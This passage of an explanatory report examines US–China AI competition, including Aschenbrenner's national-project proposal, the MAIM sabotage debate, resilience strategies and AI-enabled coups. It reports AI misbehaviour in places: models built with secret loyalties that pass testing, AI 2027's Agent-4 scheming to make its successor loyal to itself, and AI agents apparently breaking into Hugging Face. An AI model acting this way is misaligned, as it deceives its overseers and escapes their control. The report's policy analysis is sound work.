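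6. Once China can see that it has lost, Washington offers a deal. It promises not to interfere in China's affairs and shares the civilian benefits, and China accepts limits on superintelligence.

He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. He also draws on the example of Covid, when American leaders went from dismissing the danger to shutting down the country in a few weeks of early 2020.

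He thinks espionage alone would justify a project. If China can copy the weights of a superintelligence, the United States has no lead to use, and he doubts that any private company can hold out against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a successful theft may stay secret. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to secure a national project, China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier company.

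Aschenbrenner's second reason is that he thinks it reckless to let a company's chief executive control what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, by contrast, have restrained the American military for generations. He also argues that competing companies can't slow down on their own to make a model safe, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. He admits he isn't confident the government would do this competently.

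In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It suggested giving AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and giving the supplies they need the Pentagon's highest priority rating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign of how firmly Americans had come to believe in a race with China.

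The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. In 1942 the government had no atomic bomb industry to take over, so it built one in secret. AI companies already have investors, chips and customers, and much of the public uses their products.

### Forms of state control

Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government needs to own the companies. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers. The legal requirements vary considerably between the possible forms.

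**Contracts** need only money from Congress and a willing company. The government can pay for secure data centres or military models and attach conditions, but a company can decline. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). As a large customer, the government can punish a refusal, but that doesn't give it the model on its own terms.

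**Security rules** can come with a government contract, since companies that do classified work must vet their staff and guard their premises. To impose such rules on a company's own commercial research, the government would probably need a new law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many of the best researchers are foreign citizens who might fail the vetting, so tighter security could slow the project.

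**Access limits** are quicker because the Commerce Department can impose them without a vote in Congress. Under export control law, it can require a licence before a company shares a controlled technology with foreigners. Showing the technology to a foreign employee in California counts as a "deemed export". But the department gains only a veto over who uses a model, and can't tell the company what to build.

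**Compelled priorities** come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years and which lets the President make companies fill government orders first. A cloud provider might have to give the national project its next 100,000 chips and make its commercial customers wait. Forcing weaker AI companies to sell their compute to the leader, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would require a much broader reading of the act and would probably be challenged in court.

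**Ownership** is the hardest. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4% of US GDP a year, or about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Buying Anthropic alone would cost nearly ten times that, and its researchers could still resign.

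The government could also stop short of full, permanent ownership. It ran the railways from 1917 to 1920 and then returned them to their owners, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But contracts, security rules and orders to put government work first could together give Washington most of what Aschenbrenner describes without the burdens of ownership.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

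Aschenbrenner calls a lead of months "potentially decisive" in war. Elsewhere in the essay, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The claim about months is much harder to defend.

If AI compresses decades of military research into a year or two, a rival a few months behind would be fighting with an earlier generation of weapons. By the same reasoning, OpenBrain's two-month lead is worth years of ordinary research.

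But before an army can use the results of research, someone has to build the drones, sensors and interceptors, test them and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner himself expects the American arsenal to become obsolete by the early 2030s, several years after the project starts. A rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence for most of that time. For the lead to last, the United States would also have to build faster than China, which has more factories, or stop China's project before it caught up. Rendall and colleagues note that spies could also shorten the lead.

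A cyberattack, Mitre's "wonder weapon", is the strongest example of why a lead of months could matter, because it needs no new factories. It might disable a rival's power grid or data centres within days, though the rival might still have its missiles.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

Nuclear deterrence works if enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage in return. Countries therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or keep them moving on trucks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find these missiles with better sensors and analysis, sabotage them with swarms of tiny drones, and shoot down any that were left.

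The attacker has to succeed almost every time. The table gives illustrative figures for the chance of destroying every launcher if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 50 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

Missile defence makes up for some failures, but not many. Suppose five launchers survive and each fires a missile with three warheads. A defence that stops 90% of warheads stops all fifteen with a probability of

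0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. No existing defence comes close to that reliability against a large attack, and a President could not rehearse the whole operation before betting several cities on it.

The independence assumption favours the defender, though. People expect a superintelligence to make discoveries that could defeat many weapons at once, such as a sensor that reveals all of a rival's submarines or malware that disables its whole command system. In the extreme case, where a method works against every launcher or against none, a 95% chance of destroying each one is also a 95% chance of destroying them all.

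According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A defender can add decoys, dig tunnels, move its launchers more often or build more missiles. AI could help with all of this and make nuclear forces easier to hide. Others reply that people trying to predict what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas trying to predict human weapons. This is a fair warning against confident predictions, including predictions that the attack would work.

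A lead of months looks too short to disarm a large nuclear power, unless it produces a cyberattack or a means of detection that works almost everywhere at once. A longer lead, with the factories to use it, could more plausibly be enough. But a lead can be dangerous long before that point, because a government that fears for its deterrent may put its missiles on a hair trigger in a crisis, even if its fear is mistaken.

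### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should not race at all, because it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI.

At most one country can win the AI race, and it may not be the United States. Racing also makes war more likely, partly because countries can't easily judge how capable a rival's AI is. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how good a model is, so both sides may enter a crisis expecting to win. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. A weaker country might even let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

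Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that fear of an American lead would make China attack first. Chinese officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. An attack would become more likely if China could see that an intelligence explosion had begun.

Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI carries the risk of losing control of the technology. Building an AI that is both powerful and aligned takes longer than building one that is only powerful, so developers who skip the extra work gain an advantage. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes, and rivals stop sharing safety research. If several projects are running, the least careful one may determine what happens to everyone.

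Aschenbrenner agrees that misalignment is a serious danger, but he thinks it strengthens the case for a lead, because the leader has time to pause. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China does not attack before the project succeeds and the United States can then frighten or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. The American government must also care enough about safety to use its lead to pause, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also give someone the means to become a dictator at home.

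A promise to use the lead for a pause later also has no deadline, and each new Chinese advance would be a reason to put the pause off. But these objections apply to racing more than to government control. A government that had merged the companies could make all of them slow down at once, which no company can do alone.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has loosened some of its chip export controls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it mostly concerns what China does in public, and a secret Chinese project might go unnoticed, at least for a while.

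They recommend that the United States share what it learns about alignment even if China shares nothing in return, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, Americans similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research this way is easier than a treaty because nobody has to verify it. But it doesn't stop either side from racing, and some alignment methods may also make models more useful, so officials could be reluctant to share them.

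### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an order encouraging companies to give the government 30 days' early access to advanced models, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). At the end of the month the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). These events look like Aschenbrenner's moment of recognition, although the early access is voluntary.

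On 12 June the government went much further. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

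Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it said the letter gave no details that outsiders could use to judge the order.

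The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan reports that in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The suspension resembled the step in which Washington tightens security, and it showed that officials could shut off a leading model within hours, without Congress. It did not resemble a national project, because the government didn't direct Anthropic's research, merge the company with a rival or give it more compute. The order also didn't protect the weights from theft, which is what Aschenbrenner most wants the state to do.

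The White House Accord of 29 September is further from Aschenbrenner's scenario. Leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed with Trump to set up internal controls and work with independent auditors. Signing was voluntary, and the agreement seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) that the companies have promised to create their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Aschenbrenner also expected companies to cooperate "voluntarily", but by merging under government direction, whereas under the Accord they stay separate and largely supervise themselves.

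On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, coordinates policy and deals with the companies, but El Cronista found nothing that gave it power to enforce the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents.

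The Force most resembles the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which the government set up in 1939, more than two years before the full atomic bomb effort. The Force brings intelligence and defence officials into AI policy, but it has no laboratory, no data centres and no programme to build superintelligence.

Congress has had little part in this. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its plan for overseeing frontier AI so that lawmakers could use it in drafting legislation. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned against governing such an important technology without accountability. Aschenbrenner's case for government command relies on Congress and the courts to restrain the people in charge, but in 2026 the executive branch's influence over the companies grew faster than the influence of Congress or the courts over the executive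 branch.

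## Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the American project finish. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in a paper called "Superintelligence Strategy" that any great power that saw a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran the AI data company Scale AI. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence first.

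This stand-off is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a country that launches nuclear weapons can expect the other side to destroy it in return, whereas under MAIM the other side attacks first and, at least initially, targets only the AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

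### Why a state would sabotage its rival

If only one country had superintelligence, it could gain the kind of military lead that Aschenbrenner wants for the United States. It might promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in a year or two may think it has little to lose by interfering with the rival's AI projects.

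A state might also sabotage a rival's project because it fears the rival could lose control of its AI, whatever the rival's ambitions. An uncontrolled superintelligence in Nevada would endanger Canada as well as China, so even the leading state's allies might want to stop its project.

Both motives are strongest during an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. A two-month lead could then grow into one worth years of progress, as it does in *AI 2027*.

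Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their article, evidently one of the paper's authors, replies that it is both. The commenter argues that states can already cripple each other's projects and would have a motive to do so if a rival got far enough ahead, and that they should work to keep those projects vulnerable.

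### From spying to missile strikes

The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild interference to open attack. In general terms it looks like this:

1. Spies find out how far the rival has got. They may also steal its model weights, which narrows the gap without damaging anything.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly interfere with the project, for instance by degrading a training run. The rival may take the result for an ordinary fault.
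3. The state attacks data centres with malware and makes little effort to hide it.
4. It strikes the data centres physically. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Oscar Delaney, also lists the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs as a target.
5. It attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, and by then the two countries are probably at war.

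Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down after each step. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know which step will be enough.

The last step changes the kind of threat. David Abecassis explains the difference in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Deterrence by denial means persuading a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment means persuading it that it would regret succeeding. Strategists often consider denial more stable because the threat is closely tied to what is in dispute.

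Hendrycks and his co-authors also want both countries to stay vulnerable. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and they advise against fortifying AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation.

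### A red line both sides recognise

Unlike a nuclear attack, AI research can cross a line gradually, with no single day on which a rival could say it had happened. AI agents might do a fifth of a company's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after. Strategists call this "salami slicing", and Wildeford and Delaney, as well as MIRI, consider it a serious weakness of threatening sabotage as a deterrent.

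Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI on their own. They add that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws that use imprecise words like "reasonable" also restrain people.

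Vague threats work best against acts that a state would otherwise have no reason to commit, such as blacking out another country's power grid. AI companies, by contrast, work towards automating research every day. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves observe that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. A vague threat against automating research will therefore seem to forbid either the companies' normal business or nothing at all.

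### Seeing a rival approach it

Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a government has to judge what is happening inside a company's computers to see a recursion coming. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could do this reliably in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks, whose proposal Arnold criticizes, edits the magazine.

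Arnold's first worry is that spies will track the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are fairly easy to observe, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Research is also spread across many companies and sites, and it can advance in sudden jumps. Spying can also raise tensions, since an agent who can see how a model works can usually steal it too.

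These difficulties cause intelligence agencies both to miss real sprints towards superintelligence and to raise false alarms, and reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Suppose an agency watches 200 large training runs over several years, of which two are real sprints. If it raises the alarm only on strong evidence, it might catch one sprint and misread 1% of the ordinary runs, which makes about two false alarms for one true one. If it accepts weaker evidence, it might catch 90% of sprints but misread 10% of ordinary runs. It would then raise about 20 false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve would be true. A government that believes a single missed sprint would be fatal will be tempted to accept the weaker evidence.

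Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race itself, in which rivals would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM. They propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and then relying on the inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need a credible threat to get inspections, and it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't yet see. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which would mean starting near the top of the escalation ladder.

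### Means to stop the project

Sabotage is much less dependable than a nuclear strike, and Abecassis doubts it could do more than delay a large AI project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Malware that damages equipment is hard to spread across different machines at different sites before someone turns off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

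Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier targets than this suggests. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a blockade would have little effect on chips already in use, so it is better suited to slowing a long race than to stopping a short one. Wildeford and Delaney add that training may in future be spread across many smaller sites.

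But a delay can be enough. If a project needs ten months and loses 11% of its chips at the start, without replacing them, it takes

10 / 0.89 ≈ 11.2 months,

which makes it about five weeks late. That sounds trivial, but it is more than half of a two-month lead, and two such attacks would wipe out the lead. The trouble is that the leader can do the same to its pursuer, in which case both slow down and the gap stays where it was. Abecassis reports this pattern from tabletop exercises, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and carried on. He had not yet seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development.

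Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone even if sabotage usually works. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, but a state that defies it loses the programme only if the attack succeeds. If sabotage has a 60% chance of success, defying the threat still leaves a 40% chance of superintelligence.

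Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can keep its commercial and scientific AI and give up only the most dangerous route, the recursion. If it pursues the recursion anyway, it has to spend heavily on protection, and its rivals will take its refusal to negotiate as a sign that they should prepare for worse.

This is a good answer if the red line is narrow. But a narrow line around fully automated research comes very late, when a state may have little time to react. MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but nearly all frontier AI would then cross the line, and states that obeyed would give up almost as much as Rehman and colleagues say. MAIM probably can't have a red line that is both easy to respect and early enough to leave plenty of time to react.

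### Time to act

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is enough time for the other side to respond because it has planned its response years in advance. How long a recursion would take is much less certain. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Arnold and Abecassis take seriously the possibility of days or weeks.

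The ladder takes longer than a single attack because the attacker has to wait after each step to see what the rival does. Suppose a government takes two weeks to detect a recursion, two more to confirm it and reach a decision, and four weeks for each of three steps. That adds up to nearly four months. The government has enough time if the recursion takes a year. If the recursion takes two months, the government must either go almost straight to missiles or do nothing. A fast recursion therefore removes the milder steps that make the ladder relatively safe.

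Detection may also take longer than two weeks. In *AI 2027*, even the White House takes about two months to notice the intelligence explosion at OpenBrain.

### Control of escalation

Under MAD, the threat of retaliation protects each country from attack, and the same threat protects data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case MAIM would fail because nobody would dare to carry out the sabotage.

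Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same sort of American warning as proof that vague threats work. This example is awkward for their argument, because if the warning has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking the data centres connected to it. The warning would do less to prevent quiet interference with a training run, which no President would answer with nuclear weapons. But that is also the kind of sabotage most likely to cause only a delay.

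Governments also disagree about what counts as an attack. Today, training a model is normal business, while firing missiles at a company's computers is an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression, and that opinions will change once governments understand the stakes. They compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until opinions change, the victim of an attack will judge it by today's standards.

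Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attacks harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on tracing them, because fear of sabotage deters a government no matter who might carry it out. But the victim of an anonymous attack can't tell which demand it is supposed to meet, and it may blame the wrong country. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed several days to work out that the attackers were probably its own agents. A delay that long could be dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers, because the victim might suspect its rival in the meantime.

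If MAIM already described how great powers behave, one might expect some threats by now. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why there had been none beyond export controls. Washington's main step against Chinese AI in November 2026 was again an export control. Perhaps neither government thinks superintelligence is close enough to fight over. Sabotage could also have happened without becoming public, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much.

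### How a mistake could escalate

Suppose an American company starts the largest training run in its history, for a model it plans to sell to offices. A month earlier it caught a spy, so it has moved its researchers to a guarded site, stopped publishing and asked the government for help. Its AI agents write most of the code and suggest many experiments, but people still decide what to try next.

Chinese intelligence notices the electricity demand, the guards and the silence, and obtains a memo about the agents. A final sprint towards superintelligence would produce much the same signs. The analysts put the chance of a sprint at 30% and can't say how long it would take. China's leaders think that they could lose everything by waiting, and that a little secret interference will do no great harm if there is no sprint.

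So China corrupts the training run. Within days the company notices, restores a saved copy and finds traces of the intruders. It moves the run to a military site, which Chinese leaders take as confirmation of a sprint. American officials know there was no sprint, so they don't recognise the sabotage as self-defence. They conclude that China is clearing the way for a sprint of its own, and they order a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. The attack also cuts power to a nearby city, and patients die in its hospitals.

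China's next step would be a missile strike, and it has to decide soon whether to launch one, because the military site will be harder to hit once engineers have reinforced it. American officials can see this too, so they consider striking first. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral". In his own, simpler example of a misreading, China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence.

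An inspection before the first attack would probably have prevented all this, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for transparency. But the company would have had to let a foreign government examine its most valuable model a few weeks after catching a spy. A denial by telephone would have been easier, but China would have had little reason to believe it.

### Is ambiguity or speed more dangerous?

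In that story, China acts on a guess because it can't tell what the Americans are building. Getting through the uncertain period quickly might reduce the guessing. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether that would help. RAND published the collection with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

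According to the editors' summary, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long "pre-AGI zone" in which governments don't know what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race would give them a shared understanding of the risks sooner, and she expects AGI to improve predictions and reduce misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem, because competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as the models improve.

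A small calculation shows where they differ. Suppose the uncertain period carries a 4% chance each year of a war by mistake. Over ten years the total risk is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34,

or about 34%, but over three years it is only about 12%. If nothing else changes, Kreps is right and hurrying is safer. But if the rush raises the yearly risk to 15%, three years carry a total risk of 39%, which is worse than the slow path. The break-even point is about 13% a year, so hurrying helps as long as it doesn't more than roughly triple the yearly danger.

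The numbers are invented, but they show that a lot depends on the openness Kreps assumes. The editors wonder whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely, and it probably does. OpenBrain hides its best models because it is racing. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that worry Kreps with those that worry Brundage.

Other contributors look for ways to make rivals' activities easier to understand. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control would work badly for AI, because military and civilian systems are often the same and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could reassure a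 government about a rival's weapons, but it wouldn't help much with a recursion, which looks like civilian research until someone uses the results.

In the same volume, James Fearon argues against the idea that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, the main fear behind MAIM is exaggerated, but Karl Mueller of RAND points out that this fear could still start a war, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups. A country can protect its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering transparency or shared technology. He thinks retaliation is hard to rely on when the attacker may be anonymous.

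### The Rideout strategy

Mueller has since helped develop a strategy based mainly on protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make sure it can survive whatever the race to AGI brings and keep its options open afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

In Cold War language, a country could "ride out" a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. In a crisis, it could then wait to see whether an alarm was false without risking its ability to strike back. Inspired by this, Frelinger and Mueller would make the whole American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

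The first measure makes an attack less worthwhile. If a company keeps protected copies of its models and can move its work to other data centres within a week, an attacker would risk war to delay it by at most a week. The second measure reduces the pressure to race. If the United States expects to cope with whatever China's AI can do, arriving second would be a setback rather than a catastrophe, and American leaders could respond to an alarming report about a Chinese training run with some patience.

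This is close to the opposite of MAIM, in which AI projects stay vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country which fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate reveals its "belligerent intentions". Cold War history supports both views. Hidden submarines and reinforced missile silos made the superpowers calmer because they protected each country's ability to retaliate. Missile defences alarmed them because a country with good enough defences might attack first and survive the retaliation. A well-protected AI project is like the submarines if AI gives a country only an ordinary advantage, but like the missile defences if AI could make one country dominant.

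China may well assume the second. If it saw that sabotage could no longer stop an American project, it might give up on sabotage or conclude that only a larger war would work. Hendrycks and Khoja raise the same possibility for Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. American resilience reduces American fears but not Chinese or Russian ones. The strategy's own logic implies that the United States should want China to be able to withstand the race too, but policymakers in Washington would be hard to persuade.

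Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, comes closer to addressing this. He proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances to the other side, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Assurances bring back the problem of trust, but a resilient country can risk trusting its rival more because it can survive being wrong.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience is also a way to compete. AI competition consists of several contests, and a country that loses an early one can still pull ahead later if it has avoided serious damage. This holds only if the early winner doesn't gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would end the competition.

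## A small group uses AI to seize control of a state

A country's own president, or the company that supplies its AI, could seize control of its government even if the country could survive any attack from abroad. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy.

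A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually people who already hold some of that power. Until now, such groups have always needed help from people who could refuse. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, officials have to keep collecting taxes and paying salaries, and many others have to stand aside. If AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, and obeyed the plotters, the plotters could manage without them.

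### How much help past coups needed

A coup can succeed with few soldiers. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee took Seoul with about 3,500 troops, out of a South Korean army of some 600,000. He needed the rest of the army to stay out of it, and it did, partly because the president would not order other units to fight. Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote in Chile six months before the armed forces overthrew him in 1973. He could do little to keep them loyal, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

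Plotters who misjudge whether others will help them usually fail. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, which lasted about six hours. Soldiers entered the parliament building but did not drag out the lawmakers, who voted 190–0 to end it.

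Elected leaders can also dismantle democracy gradually, which political scientists call backsliding or autocratisation. Hugo Chávez failed to take Venezuela by force in 1992 and was elected president six years later. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. Backsliding requires fewer soldiers than a coup, but legislators, judges, prosecutors and officials must cooperate for years.

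A small calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot depends on 500 people, each with a 99% chance of going along with it. The chance that nobody refuses or informs on the others is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is 95%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and soldiers don't decide independently, because many of them join whichever side seems to be winning. But a plotter with fewer helpers has fewer people to worry about.

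An AI army also makes far fewer independent decisions than a human one, because a hundred thousand copies of the same model will probably all respond to an illegal order in much the same way. The plotter has no army if the model refuses, but faces no hesitation from individual soldiers if it obeys. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained the model and who can change it.

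### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A government could buy AI systems that follow instructions from the top, just as it expects its staff to. But human staff have consciences, careers to protect and oaths to the constitution, and soldiers in many countries must refuse plainly illegal orders. A leader who replaced them with obedient machines would remove these limits, and could do so openly.

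The second is a secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could make a model serve a particular person while it appears to serve its customers. An army might test the model, find nothing wrong and install it. The loyalty could also spread to later models, because companies use their models to build new ones. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plans to use this method to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 itself, rather than to a person.

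The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few people could use AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. The AI might simply do what its owners ask, without any secret loyalty, and there would be no comparable AI to oppose it. Concentrated computing power makes this easier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Economic power is spread much more widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1% of world GDP.

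Each factor can make the others worse. For example, if only one company has the best model, people outside it may not have an AI good enough to find a secret loyalty.

### A head of government automates the state

In this path an elected president gradually replaces the people who could refuse an order:

1. The government brings AI agents into the civil service to draft rules, check tax returns and choose cases for prosecutors. They save money, and ministers make sure that they follow instructions from the top. The legislature can still withhold funds or set conditions, and the supplier can reject the contract.
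2. The armed forces buy autonomous drones and vehicles because a foreign rival is doing the same. Generals can object to a chain of command that runs from the president straight to the machines. Companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons, but the government can punish them or buy from someone else.
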